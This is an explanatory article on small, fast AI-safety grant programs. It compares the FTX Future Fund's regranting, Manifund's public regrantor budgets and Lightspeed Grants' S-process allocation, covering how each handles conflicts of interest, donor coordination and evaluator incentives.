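# Manifund Regranting and Lightspeed Grants: Small, Fast Budgets in AI Safety Funding

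## What is regranting, and why was it tried again after 2022?

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to other people, called regrantors, who choose the grants. In 2023 two programs tried this, or something close to it, in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Manifund, a grants website that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, has given named experts public budgets every year since. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, ran Lightspeed Grants for a single round, which combined fast decisions by individuals with a slower pooled evaluation. Both programs worked with a few million dollars. They followed a far larger regranting program that was funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022.

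### How a regrant differs from an ordinary grant

Suppose a donor has $300,000 for AI safety and no time to study the field. She gives three researchers $100,000 each to regrant. One of them knows a graduate student the donor may never have heard of, who wants $30,000 for a six-month experiment. The researcher thinks well of the student's earlier work and offers $20,000 that week. A second researcher reads the reasons for that grant and adds $10,000. The third thinks the experiment is a dead end and gives nothing, but it goes ahead because it didn't need all three to approve it.

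A foundation would normally leave this to a program officer, an employee who recommends grants full time from the foundation's own budget. Program officers have more practice than most regrantors but less time for each grantee. Manifund argues that those at the largest AI safety funder are responsible for hundreds of grants and are often too busy to help with them. Aidan O'Gara, who makes grants at Longview, a philanthropic adviser that rarely considers grants under $200,000, was also a Manifund regrantor in 2025. Regrantors can make small grants quickly, including to projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

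An application-based fund, by contrast, waits for proposals, and several managers judge each one. A commenter on Manifund's launch post who had worked with such a fund said that its managers score each proposal and fund it if the average is high enough. If the three researchers in the example had been its managers, the sceptic's low score could have kept the experiment from being funded. That would have been a loss only if the sceptic was wrong, and the same commenter reported making better grants in a team. When one person can decide alone, more projects that a single well-informed person loves get funded, but so do more that a colleague would have been right to stop.

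### The main funders

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It planned to give away about $700 million in 2023 across all its causes, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many small grants to people who applied. It belonged to EA Funds, a set of funds connected with effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the LTFF relied on managers who spent most of their working time on the kind of work they funded and only a minority on grants. An LTFF manager could therefore easily be the same sort of person as a regrantor,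 but the LTFF made its grants through applications and a vote.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses the S-process, in which several evaluators state how valuable each additional dollar to a project would be, and software turns their answers into an allocation. SFF plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

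### The Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Foundation's Future Fund opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* gives the fund's case for regranting: "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." The program began with about 20 regrantors and by early April had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a simplified form but had no budget of their own. The fund assigned some participants to these roles at random. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

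A regrantor found the project, dealt with the grantee and sent in a recommendation. Staff screened it for possible harms and conflicts of interest but otherwise approved it by default, usually replying within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had seeded. The fund did not publish the regrantors' names.

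Fast approval mattered in the case of Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay for full-time work on biosecurity. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that would soon expire. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted the grant.

The fund's staff compared their methods in a review that they posted on July 1, 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, gave these totals:

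| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Staff's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | the model they were "most excited about" |
| Open call (over 1,700 applications) | 69 | about $26 million | fine, but costly in staff time |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | about $73 million | good, though hard to scale up |

They wrote that they would not have known about most of the regrant opportunities by default, and that the regrants seemed about as good as their other grants. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

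Later programs cite this favourable verdict, but some of the review's other figures complicate it. Staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without giving the regrantor's judgment special weight. The two findings are compatible, since a funder can miss a project that it would have liked, but they suggest that regrantors were useful more for finding projects than for having a different view of what was worth funding. Most of the money also went to large grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million, including $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, while the 110 grants under $50,000 totalled $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent everything and received more.

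All this was the fund's own assessment, less than four months in. Staff intended to review the program more systematically after the trial ended in October. They resigned on November 10, as FTX was failing (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). In their resignation letter, Beckstead and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

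In June, the Future Fund put its regranting total at $31 million, with three and a half months of the trial left. When Manifund launched its own version the next year, it wrote that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regranting. The final total is unclear, but $100 million appears to be the budget rather than the amount spent.

### The gap in 2023

With the Future Fund gone, small projects relied more on the remaining funders, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was struggling to keep up. It had made 34 grants in 2020 and made 263 in the year to March 2023. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports a median reply time of 29 days and a mean of 54, and argues that the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, was not much of an alternative. In September 2023 an LTFF manager guessed that most of the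 fund's grantees, if they applied there, would either wait many months or hear quickly that it had no time to evaluate them. This was one funder's guess about another, but the two worked closely enough for it to carry some weight.

Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) can hardly be counted as separate sources of money. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. It also covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds, and the LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the two organisations began to separate, and Open Philanthropy offered to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million, as a transitional measure. Meanwhile the LTFF put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar. That September Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, estimated the shortfall at $450,000 a month for the next six months.

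More funders might not have solved the problem, because funders can wait for one another, which people in the field call donor chicken. *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, a 2014 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains the logic with two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to pay, she does better to spend her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob. So each has a reason to hide their plans and let the other move first.

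That winter, GiveWell wanted the deworming charity SCI to raise $6.3 million. A donor who hoped for a higher total told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million. If GiveWell counted that gift towards its target, SCI would still end the season with $6.3 million, whereas it would have had $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet and given at the end. GiveWell settled on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between the two.

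Funders also wait because they are afraid to be first. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) criticizes foundations that hold back until another funder has committed, because they will not trust a project without someone else's approval. The applicant hears nothing whether funders wait out of calculation or fear, but the remedies differ. Agreeing to split the cost solves the problem for Alice and Bob. It does little for a nervous foundation, which needs another funder to go first, preferably in public and with stated reasons.

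### What the founders wanted

Austin Chen co-founded Manifold Markets, which had received $1 million through a Future Fund regrant. In the comments under Manifund's launch post, Chen wrote that "the user experience of EA grantmaking has been awful to date", referring to the speed of replies and the amount of feedback as much as the software. The post itself attributes part of the delay to committees. One person with a budget can decide faster than a group and may know people whom established funders have missed. The post also argues that regranting helps donors, because those worried about long-term risks had no equivalent of GiveWell, and choosing a trustworthy person is easier than choosing among dozens of opaque research groups.

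Chen kept the Future Fund's basic mechanism but changed much of how the program ran. Anyone could add money to a regrantor's budget, and Manifund published every grant with the regrantor's name and reasoning. Regrantors worked unpaid, partly because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives. The budgets were also much smaller, totaling about $2 million for 14 regrantors, who started with $50,000 to $400,000 each. Even so, a few weeks after handing out the budgets, Chen was worried that regrantors were spending more slowly than expected, a problem the Future Fund had had with half of its regrantors.

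Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had worked as a grantmaker for the LTFF and SFF for more than five years when Lightspeed opened in June 2023. Habryka complained that application forms were needlessly complicated, that applicants could wait months without any news, and that donor chicken, in which each funder waits for another to pay, made the wait even longer. Delays are hardest on small experiments, because a project that needs one grant for a trial and another to continue can lose months at each step. Habryka eventually wanted to answer most applicants within two weeks. For the first round, Lightspeed promised answers within 60 days, or within 14 for applicants who asked for a fast decision.

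Habryka also wanted Lightspeed to help new donors. Interest in AI risk had just risen sharply, and rich people who were newly worried about it could look for projects among friends, build a foundation, or give to a fund like the LTFF and see little of where the money went. Lightspeed would let them read the applications and choose whose judgment to follow. Habryka also meant it to compete with SFF, from which it got its method and its main donor.

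The two founders agreed that applicants waited too long but disagreed, at least in emphasis, about why. Chen removed the need for a second opinion. Habryka kept several evaluators and put them into one process that divided the cost of projects they all liked. He also let one person make a "venture grant" alone through a faster track, the only part of his process that is regranting in the strict sense.

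At first, both programs spread out decisions more than sources of funding, and did little to reduce the dependence on a few rich people. A single anonymous donor gave $1.5 million of Manifund's first $2 million or so, and Lightspeed's primary funder was Tallinn, who was already SFF's primary funder.

### The two programs from 2023 to 2026

- **June 2023:** Lightspeed Grants opens with a budget of $5 million and a deadline of July 6.
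- **Summer 2023:** Manifund announces its first 14 regrantors.
- **August 2023:** Lightspeed sends out its decisions. It never holds a second round.
- **2024:** Manifund runs its program for a second year.
- **2025:** Manifund names ten regrantors after raising $2.25 million. The group grows to 13, who give away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.
- **2026:** Manifund seeks between $2 million and $5 million for another year, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as regrantors. By July, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 regrants worth $5.1 million since the start.
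- **July 2026:** Habryka launches Lightcone Commons, a successor to Lightspeed, which plans a first round of about $20 million and a new round every three months.

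## How does money move through Manifund's regranting program?

In 2024 Gavin Leech wanted to update a survey of AI safety research that he had co-written the year before. He asked for $8,000 to write a basic version, or $17,000 to add a polished report for policymakers, and two Manifund regrantors quickly funded the basic version. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson names this as one of three regrants that went especially well. Richardson had just joined Manifund's staff, so the praise isn't independent, but the grant is small and simple enough to follow from start to finish.

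### From the donor to the grantee

Donors give money to Manifund's registered charity. They can let Manifund divide it up, add to the budget of a regrantor they already trust, or nominate a new regrantor. Large donors pay an extra 5% towards running costs. The regrantor then decides where the money goes but can't cash it out. A notice on the Manifund profile of Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training program MATS, describes the regranting budget as "not withdrawable".

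The project then needs a public page. Anyone can post one, but at launch Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and was one of Leech's two backers, later asked the research group Forethought to apply before he funded it.

A project's page lists a minimum, which the project must raise to go ahead, and a full goal. Leech's range was fairly narrow, but others are much wider. Among the proposals in Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from the summer of 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked for between $500 and $190,000 to host a founder in residence. A minimum that low gives donors little protection, since one small offer is enough to meet it.

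Nanda offered Leech $8,000, and Kidd brought the total to $9,000. When regrantors make an offer, they post their reasons as a comment on the project's page, and the offer stays pending until the project reaches its minimum funding. For example, regrantor Marcus Abramovitch's offer to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom stayed pending for about a month, until an individual donor gave the $25,000 that completed Bloom's minimum.

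The minimum partly solves donor chicken, because whoever offers first doesn't risk paying for half a project that never happens. But donors can still wait in the hope that someone else will pay for all of it. A week after the 2023 launch, regrantors had committed only about $70,000, and Austin Chen, the founder, listed "funder chicken" among Manifund's guesses about why.

Some regrantors and donors tried to encourage each other to give. When an individual gave $5,000 towards a series of AI safety hackathons, the regrantor Renan Araujo matched it. Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's site and also had a budget, considered a dominance assurance contract for another project, in which backers get a bonus if the project misses its funding target. She offered 10% matching instead, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepted the offer.

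Leech's proposal also attracted money from outside the program. Other donors gave $12,000 through the site. Matt Putz, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, learned of the proposal from a Manifund post on the EA Forum, and Open Philanthropy gave $5,000. In 2026, Manifund credited Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, with funding "the rest", which oversimplifies what happened. The gifts came to more than the $17,000 Leech had asked for, and the surplus went towards the survey's 2025 edition. The policy report never appeared, however, because Open Philanthropy chose not to fund it. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as its predecessor. Richardson would still have made the grant knowing this, while Nanda was less convinced that it had been a particularly good one.

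Manifund reviews each grant before paying it out. If it approves, it moves the money to the grantee's account on the site. The grantee signs an agreement, Manifund countersigns it, and the grantee withdraws the money by bank transfer. Manifund acts as a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and pays out money for a project that isn't a charity. Many rich people keep the money they plan to give away in a donor-advised fund, an account that usually pays only registered charities. They can't easily use it to buy a student a plane ticket, but they can give to Manifund, which can pay for the ticket.

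### What Manifund checks

Manifund reviews whether a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. Individuals and registered charities are eligible, and companies may be eligible after further checks. As a US charity, Manifund generally doesn't allow grants for political campaigns or lobbying. It can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer to its regrantors often. So the review is mostly a legal and ethical screen, and a lawful but mediocre grant would probably pass.

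Manifund has tightened its rules for regrantors a little. In an earlier version, it promised to "strongly defer" to regrantors and let them fund their own projects, with more scrutiny. Regrantors may now fund projects they advise or are involved in only "in certain circumstances" and against a stricter standard, and they generally can't pay their own salaries.

In its review of 2023, Manifund mentions rejecting two recommendations, both because it had run out of money. The harder decisions were about what a charity may fund. Holly Elmore wanted to organise people in favour of a moratorium on frontier AI, which might have involved political advocacy. While Manifund worked out how much of this it could pay for, Elmore set up a GoFundMe page for individual donors. Chen eventually gave the project some of his regranting budget. Lantern Bioworks, which wanted to prevent cavities with modified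 bacteria, was a for-profit company, so Chen and another regrantor, Isaak Freeman, bought equity instead of making a grant.

### Conflicts of interest

Regrantors often fund people they know. The program is largely meant to allow this, because regrantors can judge work that a foundation has never heard of, and a rule against personal ties would prevent many of the grants it was set up to make. For example, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, granted $10,500 for an introduction to a branch of learning theory by someone he had mentored and still worked with.

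Manifund relies mostly on disclosure instead, though regrantors sometimes recuse themselves. Joel Becker, a regrantor since 2023, came across a biosecurity proposal aimed at the UK government but had a conflict of interest with the recipient. Becker passed it to Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor who specialised in biosecurity, who gave it $41,700. The money didn't come from Becker's budget, but the conflict could still have affected the recommendation, since Becker chose the project and the person to send it to.

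Other regrantors declare a connection and still give. When regrantors funded Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, Thomas Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to a $10,000 donation. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000, disclosed working at an organisation that was collaborating with Lightcone. Both comments appear in Manifund's public ledger, so readers can discount the recommendations accordingly, but the procedure doesn't require a second, unconnected regrantor to agree.

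Interests that nobody would think to declare are harder to deal with. In 2023 MATS raised $190,000 through Manifund, of which Tristan Hume, who works at Anthropic, directed $150,000. Hubinger, also of Anthropic, gave too. Weinberg observed, approvingly, that both seemed willing to pay for the talent that MATS brought to their company. MATS may well be good for both AI safety and Anthropic's hiring, but a reader can't tell how much each consideration influenced the grants. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning". If the grant funded Nanda's own trainees, as the title suggests, it is the sort of grant the stricter standard is meant for.

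The sharpest complaint was about Manifund itself. Chen and Weinberg, who had married the month before the launch, each started with a budget of $50,000. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and seemed to owe the position to the relationship. Chen replied that they both needed to make real grants to build a good site for regrantors, and invited readers to judge the grants Weinberg had recommended. Chen answered the suggestion that $5,000 or $10,000 would be enough for testing by saying that $10,000 pays for about one regrant.

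Chen also described checking with the charity's advisers, but that was about hiring Weinberg as a programmer. Nobody outside the couple appears to have approved her budget. The critic had a point about that, whatever the quality of the grants, but could raise it only because Manifund had published the budget on its own page.

### Who gets a budget

According to a comment in Manifund's launch thread, in 2023 the main donor picked the regrantors with $400,000 budgets and Manifund picked those with $50,000. The donor chose eminent people with good judgment, who turned out to be busy. These five regrantors initiated five grants and supported 15, though Hubinger was an exception, with nine grants. The eleven regrantors with smaller budgets initiated 11 grants and supported 41, with less than a third as much money in total. Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little for the donor's picks to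 spend much time looking for projects.

Manifund could take more risks with the regrantors it chose itself. It gave budgets to a wide range of people, many of whom had made few grants or none, and accepted that some would do little. It called this approach "hits-based delegating." Fifteen people applied in the first week after launch. Manifund took on Araujo and Becker straight away, added Kidd and the forecaster Nuño Sempere later, and put others on a waiting list until it could raise more money.

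By 2025 Manifund had turned this experience into criteria for choosing regrantors. It looks first for taste in people and projects, ideally shown by a record of being early and right. Regrantors also need at least five hours a month to talk to grantees and write up grants. They need "dealflow", a steady supply of potential projects, which is easier to get for someone whose job already brings them leads, such as a manager. Manifund also tries to choose regrantors from different cities, fields and employers. It mostly avoids people who already make grants or can easily get rich donors to fund what they like, because the projects they would pick might get funded anyway.

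Manifund relaxed some of this for 2026. A good regrantor now needs at least one of taste, dealflow and "hustle", and preferably more than one. Manifund welcomes grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the foundation Macroscopic, reasoning that even professionals find projects too small or too odd for their employers. It also welcomes busy people if their work turns up good opportunities. This is a bit surprising, because busyness was the main problem with the large regrantors in the first year. Hubinger shows that a demanding job needn't rule someone out, but he was only one of the five.

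Manifund also rewards good grants with bigger budgets. In the summer of 2023, it gave Hubinger and Abramovitch an extra $50,000 each. Grantees can become regrantors too. Leech and Marius Hobbhahn both did so in 2025. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, had received one of the largest early regrants. This gives money to people whose work Manifund has seen, but if regrantors fund their acquaintances and Manifund then recruits from those grantees, the program may not reach many new people. Manifund seems aware of the problem. Its list of candidates for 2026 has a category for people with unusual networks, which contains one name and a note that the list could use more.

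### The cohorts from 2023 to 2026

| Year | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 at launch, 16 in the year-end review | About $50,000, or up to $400,000 | About $2 million announced; pools of $1.4 million and $400,000 | An anonymous donor, "D", for the large budgets; mainly an SFF grant to Manifund for the small ones |
| 2024 | 6 | About $270,000 on average | About $1.6 million announced | Not named in the announcement |
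| 2025 | 10 at first, later 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.25 million raised, $2 million given | Not named in the announcement |
| 2026 | 34 candidates | $50,000, if Manifund raises $2 million | $2 million to $5 million sought | Fundraising, including from regrantors themselves |

The two figures for 2023 differ because Manifund added four regrantors after the launch and one, the pseudonymous Qualy the Lightbulb, withdrew. Those changes would bring the total to 17, so at least one more presumably dropped out.

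The budgets for that year also add up to more than the money behind them. Five budgets of $400,000 come to $2 million, but the pool for them was $1.4 million. Eleven of $50,000 come to $550,000, but the pool for those was $400,000. Manifund had expected some of the small regrantors to leave money unspent, and for most of the year the large regrantors left money unspent too. In late December, Hubinger, Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rushed to use their budgets before they expired. They offered more than was left, so Manifund had to turn down the two grants. It apologised to both applicants and acknowledged that the deadline had encouraged regrantors to wait.

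In 2024 Manifund cut the program to a smaller group of regrantors. It named Gleave, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had all held large budgets the year before, along with Kidd and Nanda. It mostly stopped betting on unknown regrantors, although in its review it had rated that approach slightly above the large budgets. Subtracting the 2025 cycle from the ledger leaves about $3.1 million for 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the first two years together fell short of the about $3.6 million Manifund had announced.

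The 2025 regrantors differed from the ten people Manifund first announced. Manifund counts 13 regrantors for that year, but its ledger has grants from 14 people, two of whom gave only $100 each. Three of the original ten, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, have no grants listed for that cycle. Abramovitch, Kidd, Chen, Alexandra Bates and Anthropic's Ethan Perez weren't in the announcement but do have grants listed. Larsen, Mangla and Bates each gave about $100,000, while Becker gave roughly $350,000 and Nanda $450,000, apparently because they received top-ups. This time the cycle ran until the middle of 2026, so regrantors had no reason to hurry in December, and they used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. Manifund had raised $2.25 million. A 5% fee would account for most of the difference between that and the budget, though Manifund doesn't give this as the reason.

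Manifund has also changed its plans for 2026. It first proposed giving 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each if it raised $2 million, or giving 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each if it raised $5 million. Under the later list of 34 candidates, raising $2 million would provide only $50,000 per regrantor. Many of the 34 had agreed, but Manifund didn't yet know whether others were interested. On November 1, 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, hosted on Manifund's site, named no new cohort. It reported $7.05 million in donations through Manifund so far that year, but that total covers the whole platform. Some of the activity came from the Falcon Fund, a separate fund led by Abramovitch, which has $500,000 for grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000.

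### What public pages are for

Manifund hopes the public page will help grantees persuade other funders and let donors see which regrantors choose well. Other funders can also see which gaps remain.

Some evidence supports the first of these. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of the research group Timaeus, told Richardson that public backing from regrantors had probably helped a lot with later funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone contacted Kidd about funding MATS after seeing its Manifund page. Lantern Bioworks' proposal reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. In 2023, about 40 individuals gave $95,000 to projects on the site, and many of them had no earlier connection to Manifund.

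These reports come from Manifund and its grantees, who would be unlikely to know if a funder read a page and lost interest. Richardson also thinks Timaeus would probably have raised its later funding anyway. In Leech's case, a forum post brought in Open Philanthropy, so the page may have mattered less than Manifund's willingness to advertise it.

Manifund had hoped that people would see good grants in the public record and add to the budgets of the regrantors who made them. Very few did in the first year, and most individual donors gave directly to projects. Manifund itself has been the main user of the record, when deciding which regrantors to invite back.

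Some applicants like the openness itself. Brian Wang, who proposed research on antiviral drugs, called the public back-and-forth with Becker "a breath of fresh air". But Manifund admits that contact usually declined after a grant was made, and that its feedback was only slightly better than other funders'.

### What publicity costs

Manifund tells people with sensitive proposals to try the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy instead. If a regrantor's private knowledge is most valuable for sensitive work, this rule excludes some of the best opportunities.

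Privacy matters for ordinary grants too. One of the first regrants helped a PhD student with medical expenses, and a commenter at the launch thought that such details should eventually be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that public grant pages expose people with rare names more, because a search engine will easily find their pages but not a John Smith's. Chen favoured publishing almost everything but put the chance of changing course within a year at about 30%. More than three years later, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still describes Manifund as a platform where "everything is public".

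Publicity may also make people reluctant to criticise. An early Manifund newsletter praised Elmore's "stellar track record" and asked for donations. A commenter called Zach replied that Elmore's published research seemed typical and objected to one-sided requests for money. Another reader found this "unnecessarily aggressive", and Chen thought it was a strange thing to criticise. Elmore wasn't offended and largely agreed with Zach about the research, but Zach still had to defend making the criticism, and a less persistent reader might not have bothered. A third commenter was less inclined to fund projects based on descriptions meant to generate excitement, because there was no time to check how exaggerated they were.

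The comments are also lopsided because regrantors are encouraged to explain why they gave, while someone who reads a proposal and passes can say nothing. Another funder can therefore learn that Nanda liked a project but not that three others had looked at it and weren't convinced. In its first week, Manifund added upvotes and downvotes to proposals, which at least lets people register a doubt without writing it out.

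Writing the reasons also takes time. Chen suspected this was one cause of the slow start in 2023, and Manifund organised a "grantathon", an online evening when regrantors could finish their write-ups together.

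## How did Lightspeed Grants choose among about 600 applications?

Lightspeed's applicants made their case privately, while Manifund's had to do so in public. Only Lightcone Infrastructure's staff and collaborators, the evaluators and the funders could read an application, unless the applicant agreed to share it with a group of people who made fast grants. Evaluators might publish their opinions, so the form had a separate field for confidential information.

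Habryka wanted the application to take one or two hours. Applicants explained in plain words why the project was a good idea and why they were the right people for it, and gave a very rough budget. They could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million and could edit their answers after applying. Lightcone also held weekly online sessions where people who tended to procrastinate could fill in the form together. Lightspeed asked individuals to include the tax on a grant in their request, and one commenter objected that working this out could take more than two hours by itself. Habryka advised applying anyway.

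The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes applicants work harder. Chen, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), called its application the most complicated he had ever seen. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a post by one of SFF's recommenders, also criticised the form's length. The person who runs SFF replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort proposals, which would compete with careful ones for attention. Lightspeed took that risk and received about 600 requests.

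About five evaluators compared the applications. Lightspeed and its funders chose them for their general reasoning ability and because they knew many of the applicants or their referees. None of them took part in the concurrent SFF round, so Habryka thought it worthwhile for organisations to apply to both. The announced budget was $5 million. To guide applicants, Habryka listed some past grants he thought especially good, ranging from $13,000 for a group developing a self-administered COVID vaccine to $524,000 for FAR.AI. One had paid Chen and two co-founders to build Manifold Markets.

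### How the S-process divides the money

For each project, an evaluator draws a curve of marginal value, which shows how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves usually slope down, because a project's first $20,000 tends to pay for something more important than its fifth $20,000. An evaluator's curves together show the order in which that person would hand out money, whatever the total. The funders decide how much each evaluator can allocate.

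Lightspeed's software then followed four steps:

1. It worked out what each evaluator would fund with their whole budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators had paid for the same dollars of a project, it refunded the surplus. If four evaluators each gave a project $1,000, each got $750 back. The project received $1,000, and each evaluator had paid $250 of it.
3. Each evaluator's refund went to whatever came next on that evaluator's own list, regardless of what the others were funding.
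4. The software repeated these steps until the refunds were zero or very small.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $60,000 to divide among a workshop, a podcast and a course. Both think the workshop is the best use of the first $40,000. Ana would put everything after that into the podcast. Ben would give the course up to $30,000 before funding the podcast.

| Pass | Ana's choices so far | Ben's choices so far | Refund to each |
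|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workshop $40,000, podcast $20,000 | Workshop $40,000, course $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | Workshop $40,000, podcast $40,000 | Workshop $40,000, course $30,000, podcast $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | Workshop $40,000, podcast $45,000 | Workshop $40,000, course $30,000, podcast $15,000 | $2,500 |
| End | Workshop $40,000, podcast $50,000 | Workshop $40,000, course $30,000, podcast $20,000 | About zero |

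In the first pass, both pay the full $40,000 for the workshop, so each gets half back. Ana spends her refund on the podcast. Ben brings the course up to $30,000 and puts the other $10,000 into the podcast, but Ana has already covered that $10,000, so they split it and each get $5,000 back. From then on, they spend their refunds on the podcast, and each refund is half the size of the one before.

The workshop gets $40,000, the podcast $50,000 and the course $30,000, which adds up to the $120,000 they started with. If Ana and Ben had each paid for their own choices, the workshop would have received $80,000, twice what either wanted to give it. It might have received nothing if each had waited for the other to fund it, a situation called donor chicken.

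SFF uses a slightly different procedure, in which the software lets the evaluators take turns allocating small amounts, each to their best remaining option. In this example, it would give the same totals. But if the workshop had been Ana's first choice and Ben's second, Ana would have funded part of it before Ben started contributing. Under Lightspeed's refunds, they would still have split the cost evenly, as long as Ben had enough money left after funding his first choice.

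In both versions, a project can be funded without majority support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that the S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its results don't represent the group's average opinion. Ana can fund the podcast even if Ben is lukewarm about it. As in regranting, one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough, but that evaluator has to wait for the round to finish, and the others can try to change his or her mind in the meantime.

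### Can evaluators game it?

Now suppose Ben wants all the money left after funding the workshop to go to the course. If he ranks the projects honestly, each of the three gets $40,000. If he leaves the workshop off his list because he expects Ana to fund it, Ana pays for all of it, the course gets $60,000 and the podcast gets only $20,000. Ben gets more of what he wants by understating how much he likes the workshop, so donor chicken now happens between evaluators instead of funders.

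Habryka told Chen that his answer is to let the funder decide last. Funders read the evaluators' reasoning, look for anyone who seems to be gaming the process, and can then cut that person's budget. They can also see what an extra million dollars would pay for before deciding to give it, and they can withdraw completely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an SFF recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators can take part honestly and things will go well, and that they can't manipulate the process much without being obvious. That seems plausible for a handful of evaluators who know each other and discuss their choices. But the safeguard depends on funders having time to check, and one attraction of the process for a busy funder is that it takes less time than building a foundation.

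Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than gaming, because the software uses the curves even when they don't match what the evaluator believes. In 2021 SFF's software drew each curve by default as a straight line, falling from the value of the project's first dollar to zero at the largest amount the project could use. Suppose there is enough money to fund every dollar worth at least half as much as the best one. A project whose first dollar is as valuable as any, and which could use up to $200,000, then gets $100,000. If the applicant persuades the evaluator that the project could use up to $400,000, it gets $200,000, even if the first $100,000 would pay for the same work as before. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but applicants still had a reason to ask for a lot.

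SFF still had trouble with curves five years later. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes a smart, experienced recommender whose curves initially gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and who changed some of them after the author disagreed. A recommender who thought they might be the person described replied that the curves had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism. Lightspeed acknowledged that its own method relied on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions."

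### Venture grants

Applicants who couldn't wait for the main round could tick a box and briefly explain the urgency to be considered for a venture grant from one person. Ticking the box didn't affect their chances in the main round, and more than 200 applicants asked to be considered for both. Habryka also recommended the fast option to people who weren't sure they would go ahead, because withdrawals were difficult to handle once the software had divided the money.

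Lightspeed had no venture budget of its own but let members of SFF's speculation grants program spend their existing fast-grant budgets on its applicants. Habryka planned a separate program for the next round but found it quicker to borrow SFF's.

That program was then about a year and a half old. In January 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had invited him to join, with $200,000 to distribute. SFF describes such a budget more cautiously, as a spreadsheet entry recording how much weight it plans to give a person's suggestions. Tallinn doubled the budgets after FTX collapsed, according to *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets FTX grantees*. A commenter there understood this as bringing forward money from the next round rather than adding to the total. The program had started with $4 million. It grew to about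 20 people with $10 million, according to *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, and by February 2025 it had about 40 people with $20 million.

### How SFF scores a speculation grant

Lightspeed said only that it would raise or lower a venture grantor's budget based on how valuable their grants turned out to be. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave a formula in *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), but warned that it might change.

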